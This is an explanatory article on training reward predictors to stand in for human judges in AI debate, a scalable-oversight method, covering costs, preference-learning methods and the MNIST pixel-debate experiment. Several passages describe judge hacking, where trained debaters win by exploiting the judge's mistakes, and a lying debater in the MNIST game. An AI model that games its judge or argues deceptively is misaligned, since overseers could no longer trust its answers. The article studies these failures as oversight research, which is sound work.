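# Training reward predictors to stand in for human judges in AI debate

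## Why human judges run out of time, and the stand-in proposed in 2018

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to train AI systems to answer questions that people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a person decides which one won, and training rewards the winner. This is a form of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check unaided. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the debate method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They noted that people may not have time to judge every debate, so they suggested training a model on a limited number of human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates.

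### Training on a judge's verdicts

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces an output such as an answer or an argument and receives a numerical reward for it. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's internal parameters to make outputs similar to the highly rewarded ones more likely, and the process repeats. In Go, the rules of the game determine the reward, but no rule can do this for a question like whether to interview a job candidate, so a judge has to. The reward might be 1 if the judge decides in favour of the answer and 0 if the judge decides against it.

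The policy therefore learns whatever wins verdicts. If the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones, the policy learns to be right, but with a poorer judge it may learn to win without being right. Training also repeats this cycle a great many times and needs new verdicts each time.

Irving and colleagues arrive at debate by asking how much of a task a person can handle. A person can demonstrate some tasks, like saying what is in a photograph, and a model can learn them by imitation. For other tasks, the person can't demonstrate success but can recognise it. Few people could control a robot's joints to make it do a backflip, but anyone can watch two attempts and pick the better one. On harder tasks, the person can't reliably recognise success either, because the answer contains a flaw too subtle for them to notice. A model could be trained to point out flaws, but its criticisms may also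 contain flaws that need pointing out, and so on. Debate takes this process to its limit by letting each side attack whatever the other has just said.

### The debate game

The simplest version has two debaters, Alice and Bob, and runs as follows.

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
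4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum game), and each trains to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge follows instructions in plain language, for instance that the winner is whoever said the most useful true thing. Alice and Bob can be two copies of the same model, which keeps them equal in strength. This is called self-play. The game is used for training. When the finished system is asked a question, it can stop after step 2 and give its answer, so the judging is needed during training.

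The paper's example is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. The judge cannot know from that answer alone whether somewhere better exists. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater resigns because it has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. It does not stop when the judge feels sure, because the judge may well have felt sure after hearing about Bali, and again after hearing about the passport, and was missing something both times.

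Alice and Bob follow one line of argument and leave out other points that bear on the choice, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. A debater who abandons that line ("wait, no, Hawaii") loses. The full case for an answer is a tree of points and counterpoints far too large to show anyone. Irving and colleagues are betting that strong opponents will each choose the branch most damaging to the other, so that a single path is good evidence about the whole tree.

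The bet depends on the researchers' central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They illustrate it with a version for human players, in which two debaters see a photograph that the judge cannot see, and each may reveal one pixel. Alice says, truthfully, that the picture shows a cat and that a small rectangle is centred on its green eye. Bob has to argue for a dog, so he cannot admit that the rectangle shows a green eye and says it shows a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. After each lie, Bob needs another that fits the surrounding facts, until the two disagree about a single pixel and Alice reveals it. In OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post that announced the paper, the researchers report playing this game informally. The honest player tended to win, and the researchers usually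 slowed the judge's questioning to give the liar a fair chance.

If the central claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone. They write that whether lying is harder in any particular setting is an empirical question.

### What a million verdicts would cost

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) had people judge debates between language models about factual claims on COVID-19. Each judge read three rounds of argument, commented in writing, and gave a verdict with a confidence rating. This took about 11 minutes on average, or about 82 hours over 448 debate sessions.

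If we round this down to ten minutes and assume that a training run needs a million debates (a number invented for illustration, not taken from any experiment), judging them would take about 167,000 hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 83 people judging full time for a year, and repeating a failed run would take the same again. One person could judge five thousand debates in about 833 hours, or five months of full-time work.

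Five thousand human verdicts would be a large but plausible collection. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gathered 889 judgements in the first three of seven small experiments they ran before their main one. They needed different questions for each experiment because a person's first judgement of a question would influence any later one. Studies collect far more verdicts when models do the judging. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by language models, or roughly 150 for each human decision.

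Debates also take longer to judge than the video clips used in earlier work on which the 2018 proposal drew. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and asked which they preferred. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. In five hours, a contractor could compare 4,500 pairs of clips at four seconds each, but could judge only 27 debates at 11 minutes each. Even with such short clips, Christiano and colleagues called using human feedback directly as the reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

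Long pieces of AI work would take even longer to judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton about research at Google DeepMind, considers tasks on which a single attempt can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process and produce. It calls fast human judgement of such attempts "hopelessly impractical". A million tokens of English is very roughly 750,000 words, or fifty hours of reading at an ordinary pace.

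One could try to reduce the human judging needed within each debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, measure the demands of training in queries to human judgement, and argue that if the rules of the debate cap those queries, the computations under debate can grow without requiring more of them. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how few bits of a debate the judge must read to decide it correctly. In one of their protocols, Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to a single step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation laid out as a circuit of *s* logic gates, the judge needs to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, which identify the gate Bob means and give Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs. For a million gates, that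 is about 23 bits.

These theorems assume ideal debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes, and they measure the judge's work in bits, which are hard to translate into minutes of a person's attention. They also don't reduce the number of debates. With a million debates, a person would still have to look at something a million times. The stand-in proposed in 2018 would reduce that number.

### "Human time is expensive"

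Irving and colleagues describe the stand-in in four sentences under the heading "Human time is expensive", in a list of complications that the simple game leaves out. The general idea had already appeared in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes an office-cleaning robot whose real objective is how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Because nobody has hours to spend on every training example, the paper suggests consulting the real objective rarely and a quicker approximation, possibly a learned one, often. In debate, the real objective is a person's verdict, and the learned approximation is a reward predictor, a model trained on human verdicts to predict what a person would decide.

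Each of the four sentences carries its own claim, and a reader could accept some of them while rejecting others.

- Models can learn to predict human verdicts. People judge some debates, and a model trains on their verdicts, by the method that Christiano and colleagues had used for video clips, until it can forecast the verdict on a debate that no person has judged.
- The predictor can judge most debates. In the illustrative budget, people would judge 5,000 and the predictor the other 995,000. Irving and colleagues put no figure on "most", and the passage leaves open which debates people should keep for themselves.
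- The predictor can be less capable than the debaters, and so needs less data. This follows, they write, from their assumption that judging a debate is easier than debating, rather as a novice can count the score at the end of a Go game without being able to find any of the winning moves.
- People can measure how well the predictor matches them. They show the same debate to a person and to the predictor, and compare the two verdicts.

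The argument depends most on the claim about capability, which Irving and colleagues introduce with the word "critically". They reason that because judging is easier than debating, a less capable model can do it, and that a less capable model needs fewer human verdicts for training. If judging were as hard as debating, every improvement in the debaters would require an equal improvement in the judge. Training that judge would take more of the already scarce human verdicts, and the saving might disappear. Complexity theory offers some support for using a weak judge in an idealised setting, but it remains an assumption that this works for people and language models.

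Measuring how well the predictor matches human judges also takes their time, because each comparison requires another human verdict. Checking 500 debates would add about 83 hours to the illustrative budget.

Later in the paper, Irving and colleagues return to the stand-in because of competition. A developer can generate simulated experience much faster than it can put questions to people, so a method that waits for human judges may lose out to one that does not, even if the faster method gives an unsafe result. Models of human judges would narrow the gap in speed, though the researchers grant that competing with pure simulation may still be hard. OpenAI's announcement describes a more permanent role for the stand-in, with debates eventually judged by humans "or models trained from sparse human judgements".

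### A trained predictor and a prompted model

Irving and colleagues proposed a stand-in trained specifically on human verdicts, at a time when open-ended dialogue models were, in their words, "far from human performance". Researchers now have the easier option of giving the debate to a general-purpose large language model (LLM), with written instructions known as a prompt, and asking it who won. An LLM judge used this way needs no human verdicts on debates.

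Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) train debaters in this way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an LLM judge supplies the reward. Their judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is smaller than the model being trained and is not updated while the debaters learn. It votes eight times on each attempt, and the average is the reward, so if six of the eight votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. Eight human votes at ten minutes each would take 80 minutes per attempt.

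Either a reward predictor or an LLM judge can stand in for the human judge, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton mention both when they explain why training needs a stand-in. A reward predictor learns to reproduce verdicts that people gave, so any departure from what people would decide is an error. An LLM judge instead answers the question in its prompt, such as whether Alice's solution is correct. Its developers trained it on a great deal of human writing, and often on human ratings, but nobody trained it to match the way people judge these debates, so it might agree with them closely or hardly at all.

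The distinction matters because much of the recent evidence concerns LLM judges. Experiments with them can show whether a weaker model can judge stronger debaters, and what happens to a frozen judge when debaters train against it. But because these experiments don't train the judge on human verdicts, they can't show how many verdicts a reward predictor would need. We can only infer whether a predictor trained on human verdicts would share the weaknesses of a prompted model.

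In the 2018 plan, people supply the verdicts that the reward predictor is trained to imitate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton instead expect people to design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol.

### From the stand-in to the person, and from the person to the truth

A stand-in can fail in two distinct ways. It can decide differently from the human judge it replaces, or it can match the judge perfectly and still be wrong because the judge is wrong.

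Suppose, for illustration, that people give the right verdict on 80% of debates and a predictor agrees with them on 95%. If every verdict is a choice between two sides, the predictor is right on 75% to 85% of debates, depending on how many of its disagreements with people are errors and how many happen to correct human mistakes. More human data of the same quality could raise the agreement to 100%, but the predictor would then be right on exactly 80% of debates, because it would repeat every human mistake.

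Experimenters can measure how far the stand-in's judgments differ from a person's by showing both the same debate. To measure how far the person's judgments differ from the truth, they also need to know the correct answer in advance (the ground truth), which nobody does for the questions where people most want to use debate.

Irving and colleagues discuss several ways people might judge badly. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They may fail to follow a long debate even when they could check each step by itself, or meet concepts they do not understand. Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that people make simple mistakes when short of time, attention or care. Cutting each verdict from ten minutes to two would therefore save hours but probably lead to more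 mistakes. Casper and colleagues also explain that a model trained on human judgments learns what people approve of, and a policy can then exploit the difference between what is good and what people rate as good.

Judge hacking means winning a judge's approval by exploiting its mistakes instead of improving the work. Both gaps make this possible, and debaters may learn to exploit them during training. The UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) assumes that people answer at most some small fraction ε of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones. But that fraction depends on which questions are counted. People might err on one in a hundred of the questions they ordinarily meet, while debaters trained to win steer them towards that hundredth. One commenter on the post asks how an experiment could establish ε where no ground truth exists,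 which seems a fair objection.

A reward predictor that matches people's judgments of early, clumsy debates may not match their judgments of the debates that trained debaters later produce. This is distribution shift, a change between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is later used on. OpenAI's announcement lists it among the problems that debate is not meant to solve.

Experiments with LLM judges often involve no human judges. Kenton and colleagues used mathematics problems with known answers, kept those answers out of the debate training, and scored the judge against them. This measures the stand-in's accuracy directly, without comparing its verdicts to human ones. The score therefore does not show whether people would have given the same verdicts or, if the stand-in did badly, whether they would have done better.

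## Learning a reward predictor from a few hours of human comparisons

For debate, Irving and colleagues wanted to borrow a method that Christiano and colleagues had developed a year earlier for simulated robots and Atari video games. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with the game or simulator, and a reward predictor trained on that feedback supplied the reward throughout.

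### Acting, comparing and refitting

Three processes run at the same time.

1. The policy acts in the game or simulator. The predictor scores every step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total score.
2. The system cuts short clips from the policy's behaviour and shows a person two at a time. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or answers that they can't tell.
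3. The predictor trains on the comparisons collected so far, and the policy then practises on its updated scores.

The three processes run at the same time, so the policy keeps training against the current predictor while a contractor compares two clips. The reward therefore changes as the policy learns, and Christiano and colleagues chose learning algorithms that cope well with a changing reward.

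The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than numerical scores. It is easier to see which of two robots moved further to the right than to decide whether one deserves a six or a seven. Contractors received written instructions to pick the clip in which "better things happen", along with a short guide for each task. Before labelling an Atari game, they played it for five minutes.

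### From hidden scores to a predicted choice

The person never gives a number, but the policy needs one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, connects the two by assuming that each clip has a hidden score and that people usually, though not always, choose the clip with the higher one. Let R₁ be the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps in the first clip, and R₂ the same sum for the second. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

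P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the scores are 2 and 1, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because only the difference matters. Elo ratings in chess work the same way: the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Since the absolute level of the scores is arbitrary, the researchers rescale them to a fixed average and spread before the policy trains on them.

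To fit the scores, the predictor minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the predictor gave a low probability to what the person actually chose. For one comparison it is

loss = −[μ₁ log P + μ₂ log(1 − P)]

where μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the person chose the first clip, the reverse if they chose the second, and both are ½ for a tie. The system discards a comparison if the person couldn't tell. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first clip and 1.31 if they chose the second. Training changes the predictor's parameters to reduce the total over all the comparisons.

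The plain formula handles careless mistakes badly. If two clips differ by ten points, the predicted chance that a person chooses the worse one is about 1 in 22,000, so a single mistaken click adds a loss of 10 and can distort the scores. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random. The predicted preference becomes 0.9 × P + 0.05, which lowers the 73% to 71% and cuts the loss from the mistaken click to about 3.

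### Three predictors and their disagreements

The researchers usually trained three predictors and averaged their normalised scores. Each predictor learned from its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement. They also held out 1/e of the data (about 37%) for each one, to check that the predictor hadn't just memorised its training examples. They adjusted a penalty on large parameter values to keep the loss on the held-out data between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

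The group of predictors, called an ensemble, also helps decide which clips people see. The system draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, has each predictor forecast the winner of each pair, and keeps the pairs on which the forecasts vary most. If all three predictors give the first clip a high probability of winning, a person's answer will probably improve them little.

Choosing the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most did worse on some tasks than choosing pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues call the method a crude approximation, and would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be. They don't explain the failures, but one reason may be that predictors also disagree about confusing clips, for which a person's answer may be little better than chance.

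### What the labels bought

On eight simulated robotics tasks, the researchers knew the true reward function but hid it from the policy. With 700 human comparisons per task, which take about 47 minutes at four seconds each, the policies performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. The researchers also tried labels from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Human labels were 50% to 100% as efficient as the program's, except on a task with a four-legged robot, where they did better, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour robots that were standing upright.

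Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. In the driving game Enduro, the policy trained on human labels played better than one trained on the true score with the same kind of algorithm, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. In Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow. In Space Invaders and Breakout, even a policy trained on the program's error-free labels did worse than one trained on the true score.

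The method also worked for behaviours for which nobody had written a reward function. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which one of the researchers supplied in under an hour.

People spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each task. The results with human labels come from single runs, and one of the researchers did the labelling for two of the robotics tasks, so small differences between tasks don't mean much. The main finding, that a few thousand quick judgements can stand in for a reward function in tasks like these, seems secure.

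### Labels collected only at the start

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. In one test they gathered all the labels at the beginning of training, and the results were poor. The predictor captured only part of the true reward, and the policy maximised that part. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. This may be because a beginner at Pong loses points constantly and hardly ever wins one, so the early clips taught the predictor more about losing points than about winning them.

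In the normal version, people keep labelling comparisons throughout training, at a declining rate. For the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy and the rest from later ones. For Atari, the predictor trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that old labels would not outweigh new ones. If 5,000 human verdicts on debates followed the robotics schedule, 1,250 would be on debates between untrained debaters and 3,750 on later debates. Spreading out the labelling takes no more human time in total, but people have to be available throughout training.

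Even then, the predictor may work only for the policy it was trained alongside. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this by freezing a predictor and using it to train a new policy from scratch. In a simulated running task, they varied how long the first policy trained between rounds of labelling while keeping the number of labels the same. With more training, the first policy ran better, but new policies trained on its predictor ran worse. The clips from the longer training showed mostly good running, and the researchers suspect that the predictor had learned too little about bad running to train a policy that was just starting to learn.

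In a much simpler task with two rooms, averaging five predictors removed the failures. The labels in both tasks came from a program, and McKinney and colleagues warn that fixes from small experiments may not work at larger scale. Still, a predictor that has successfully trained one pair of debaters may fail to train a new pair from scratch.

### From two clips to one debate

To use the method for debate, a developer would replace the pair of clips with a debate transcript and label it with the name of the debater the person thinks won. The loss would stay the same. The predictor could score each debater from the transcript, and the Bradley-Terry formula would turn the two scores into the probability that a person would choose a given debater.

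A simple way to keep the game zero-sum is to subtract 0.5 from each debater's predicted chance of winning. With scores of 2 for Alice and 1 for Bob, and no allowance for random answers, Alice's predicted chance is 0.73, so she receives 0.23 and Bob receives −0.23. If the predictor overrates an argument, the error raises the reward of the debater who made it and lowers the other's by the same amount.

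The robots received a predicted reward at every step, but the debaters would receive one for the whole debate, so the learning algorithm would have to determine which statements led to it. Christiano and colleagues could choose the length of their clips, and found that longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame. A debate transcript is harder to cut into shorter pieces. In the vacation debate, the judge favours Bali after two statements and changes their mind after the third, so a label on the first two would train the predictor towards the wrong verdict.

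Debates are also inherently harder to judge. The contractors were told to decide only on events they saw in the clip, where a robot's fall is easy to see. A debate judge has to decide about things outside the transcript, such as whether expedited passport service takes two weeks. The 10% allowance for random answers doesn't correct for systematic mistakes, so if a certain kind of misleading argument fools most judges, the predictor will reward it too.

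Discarding the clips that people mark "can't tell" does little harm when there are plenty of clear ones. But if people discard the debates they can't follow, the predictor trains on the easier debates and still has to score the hard ones during the debaters' training.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labels at the US minimum wage, and concluded that spending less on labels would soon bring little further benefit. At 11 minutes each, 5,500 debates would take about 1,000 hours to judge and cost roughly $7,300 at the same wage. Judges who understood the subject would presumably cost more.

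The 2017 robotics predictor was a tiny neural network trained from scratch. Training a predictor for debates should be easier in one respect, because it can start from a language model already trained on English text. We therefore can't infer much from the 700 and 5,500 comparisons about how many verdicts it would need.

### How many labels a language predictor needs

The closest evidence comes from training chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward predictor, usually called a reward model in that field, learns from their choices. Researchers often use far more labels than Christiano and colleagues did. For example, the experiments in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) use 155,577 human comparisons from public collections.

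*Edu-QuRating* (2026) trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters to predict which of two texts is better for teaching, and measured how the number of labels affected its accuracy. The loss on held-out pairs fell from 0.307 with 20,000 comparisons to 0.264 with 100,000 and 0.245 with 200,000, but only to 0.244 with 400,000. The labels came from a language model, so a predictor of human choices might level off at a different number of comparisons. Still, judging 200,000 debates at 11 minutes each would take one person about 37,000 hours, or 18 years of full-time work.

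Choosing more carefully which answers to compare might reduce that number. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) combines fresh labels with a more elaborate search for disagreement. The policy writes sixteen answers to each prompt. An ensemble of 100 small networks, attached to one shared language model, predicts the labeller's choice between every two answers, and the pair with the most varied predictions is sent for labelling. The predictor and the policy are both updated after every 64 choices. In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The method would request a choice between "positive" and "Neutral", but not between "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", because that choice would reveal almost nothing.

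With fewer than 20,000 choices, this approach matched the ordinary method's results from 200,000 choices about the initial policy's answers. Choosing queries by disagreement, which had sometimes hurt in 2017, seems to have helped a lot here. If the same reduction in choices carried over to debates, 20,000 verdicts would take about 3,700 hours, or just under two years of work for one person.

But a larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, simulated all of those choices using the Bradley-Terry formula, which the predictor also used. The same simulator then graded the finished policies. Real people don't follow the formula so closely, so the saving could be smaller when they make the choices. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, by extending fitted curves well beyond their data. They mention that their method might apply to debate, as a richer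 form of feedback.

*ResponseRank* (2025) tries to get more from each comparison by estimating how strongly people prefer the winner. In a dataset where four people had judged every pair, treating agreement among them as a sign of a strong preference raised the predictor's score on a standard test by 3.0 percentage points. Asking people how strong their preference was raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance, and using their response times didn't help. Agreement between judges may also be a better signal in debates than confidence ratings like those in the COVID-19 debates. But the ratings take almost no effort to collect, while using four judges takes 44 minutes of judging per debate.

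Language models can also do most of the labelling. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had people check a relatively small set of comparisons under a strict protocol, then had language models label others using similar human-labelled examples as a guide. They also looked for new comparisons resembling those the current predictor got wrong, which finds its weak spots more directly than measuring disagreement does. They ended up with 26 million pairs.

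Their smallest predictor has 0.6 billion parameters and averaged 70.9 across seven benchmarks. An earlier predictor with 70 billion parameters scored 71.6, and GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024 prompted to act as a judge, scored 70.4. This gives some support to Irving and colleagues' claim that a predictor can be less capable than the models it judges. It doesn't support their further claim that a less capable predictor needs less data, since this one was trained on 26 million pairs.

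Machine labels also differ from human ones. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, a language model's labels matched the original human labels 68% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. Some of the mismatch must come from differences in taste, since people don't always prefer the same answer either. Even so, a predictor trained mainly on a language model's labels partly learns to imitate that model.

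### Accuracy on a new policy's answers

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains that a reward predictor usually can't represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the answers in its data. If those answers all come from the first policy, the approximation will generally be worse than it could be for a later policy's answers, even with unlimited data from the first policy.

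Their remedy is to reuse the old labels with different weights. If the current policy is three times as likely as the first policy to write one answer in a pair, and twice as likely to write the other, that pair counts six times as much when they refit the predictor. They tested this on a summarisation task with a small model, using a large reward model in place of the human. Repeating the process over three stages raised the share of summaries preferred to a reference from 62.9% to 73.6%.

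Training normally penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point. Ackermann and colleagues also moved that starting point forward at each stage, which may account for much of the gain. In a separate run, this change alone raised the figure from 59.6% to 67.5%, compared with 71.7% for the full method. Reweighting can also do little if trained debaters discover arguments that the first debaters would almost never have made, because hardly any of the old labels cover such arguments.

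A frozen predictor doesn't always go wrong. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) adjusted a judge's confidence using answers from four language models, froze the judge, and trained a fifth model against it. The paper checked 25,600 of the fifth model's answers in each run, and the average reward never rose above the true share of correct answers. But the fifth model was small, and the judge was estimating whether an answer was correct, which an answer key can settle. A predictor of human verdicts on debates has a vaguer target, and the debaters are trying to sway it.

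A good score on a fixed test is also not enough to choose a predictor. In *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), each prompt makes only one of several differently styled answers suitable, and the best of 24 reward models picked that answer 49.27% of the time. A predictor for debate may need less of this flexibility, since every judge can follow the same instructions about who should win.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares trained judges with untrained ones by using each to train a policy. With judges that reason before answering, the trained judge's policy peaked at a rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the untrained judge's policy was at 542. With judges that answer directly, the trained judge's policy stayed ahead throughout. The judge that was most accurate on a fixed test was not always the best one to train against. A developer watching only the predictor's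 own scores could miss a fall in the policy's rating, and the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends also testing the policy with independent measures.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that high accuracy was necessary for good RLHF results but did not guarantee them. It similarly recommends using the method behind a high-scoring reward model to train a new one for one's own setting, instead of reusing the finished model. A team training debaters would then need verdicts on its own debaters' transcripts, including those from later in training.

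## A weak trained judge and stronger debaters in the MNIST experiment

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to argue that a judge can be weaker than the debaters, and then tested a small trained judge on debates about handwritten digits.

### How debate extends what a judge can decide

Complexity theory sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. In their argument, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program, H, that reads a statement and outputs "true" or "false". H must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. The debaters can have unlimited computing power.

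On its own, H can answer only the questions that a fast program can answer, a class called P. If H only has to check a solution that someone else supplies, it can handle the larger class NP. For example, nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find the two prime factors of a 600-digit number, but any computer can quickly multiply two proposed factors to check them. Irving and colleagues compare P to training a model on correct answers, and NP to ordinary reinforcement learning, where a person judges the model's answers.

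Some answers are hard to check even once you have them. If Alice says that Alaska is the best place for a vacation, a judge working alone would have to compare it with everywhere else. If Bob can name an alternative, the judge only has to compare two places, because Alice loses if the judge prefers Bob's. One reply can therefore settle a choice among thousands of destinations, provided Bob is good enough to find the best reply.

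Longer debates can answer even harder questions. In the table, *q* is the question, each *x* or *y* is a statement by a debater, ∃ means "there is", and ∀ means "for every".

| Procedure | When the answer is yes | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The judge answers alone | H(*q*) | P |
| Alice makes a case and the judge checks it | ∃*x* H(*q*, *x*) | NP |
| Alice makes a case and Bob replies | ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P |
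| The number of turns can grow with the question | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … H(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it takes an astronomically long time. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved this. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a fast judge with which perfectly played debates give the right answer. They describe the connection to real debates only as an analogy.

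### Counting the primes up to 16

Counting the primes up to some very large number is a problem in PSPACE. Testing whether a single number is prime is quick, but there are far too many numbers to test one by one. In a debate, the judge needs to test only one of them.

For example, suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to seven. At least one of them must then be false, so Bob points to a false one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way.

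| Range | Alice's claim | How she splits it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 primes | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 primes | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 primes | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 prime | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

The judge checks four additions, such as 4 + 3 = 7, and then checks whether 9 is prime. It is 3 × 3, so Bob wins. Alice could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but Bob would still have traced it to a single number. If she had claimed six primes and split the ranges truthfully, Bob would have had no false claim to challenge.

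Doubling the range adds only one split, so the judge's work barely increases. A debate about the primes up to a trillion takes about 40 splits. The debaters, though, have to know how many primes are in each range they discuss, which requires them to be much more capable than the judge.

Debaters may need to be impossibly capable, because an honest debater in the 2018 theorem might have to carry out exponentially many steps to work out what to say. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives protocols that an honest debater can win with polynomial computation, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computation. It also explains why debate needs two debaters. A 1992 theorem shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a fast checker of any true answer to a PSPACE problem. But the proof needs the problem to have a precise mathematical definition, and the result fails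 when the checking relies on a black box such as human judgement, a limitation that two competing provers avoid.

### Go and its perfect referee

Go is a more familiar illustration. Two players can debate whether a position is winning for Black by playing the game out from there, and even a novice can count the final score. Irving and colleagues point out that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, already works this way, with the rules of Go as its judge. It reached superhuman strength through self-play under the same simple rules.

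The comparison is encouraging about capability, but less so about learning to judge. The rules of Go always determine the winner correctly, and AlphaZero's developers could write them down without collecting any examples. A reward predictor has to learn its rules from a sample of human verdicts, and it will get some of them wrong. The MNIST experiment is closer to this situation because its judge also learned from examples and makes many mistakes.

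### Debating a digit one pixel at a time

Most AI systems in 2018 were weaker than people, so the researchers gave the debaters an advantage over the judge in information rather than ability. The debaters saw a whole picture, and the judge saw a few pixels of it.

The pictures came from MNIST, a standard collection of small, white-on-black handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network with a design taken from a programming tutorial. The researchers trained it to name a digit from six randomly chosen non-black pixels, using the correct digits as labels. Its accuracy was 59.4%, compared with about 10% for guessing. Another judge, trained on four pixels, reached 48.2%.

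They then froze the judge and played the following game.

1. An honest player claims the true digit, and a liar claims a different one.
2. The players take turns revealing one non-black pixel each, up to a total of six (or four). They cannot lie about what a pixel looks like.
3. The judge gives each of the ten digits a score, based on the revealed pixels. The player whose digit has the higher score wins.

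The untrained players chose their moves using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. Before every move, the search ran through 10,000 continuations and had the judge score the final set of pixels in each. The researchers also played each of the nine possible lies three times per image to reduce the noise in the search. With six pixels per debate, one image required about 1.6 million scores. A person who took four seconds over each would need 1,800 hours, so this kind of debater would not be possible without a stand-in judge.

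The liar won an image if any of the nine lies worked. Averaged over who moved first, the honest player won as follows.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar not committed | Honest wins, both committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

So the judge was much more accurate with four pixels chosen by two opponents than with six chosen at random. Irving and colleagues suggest that a picture probably contains more pixels that are convincing evidence for the truth than for a lie, which gives the honest player better pixels to choose from.

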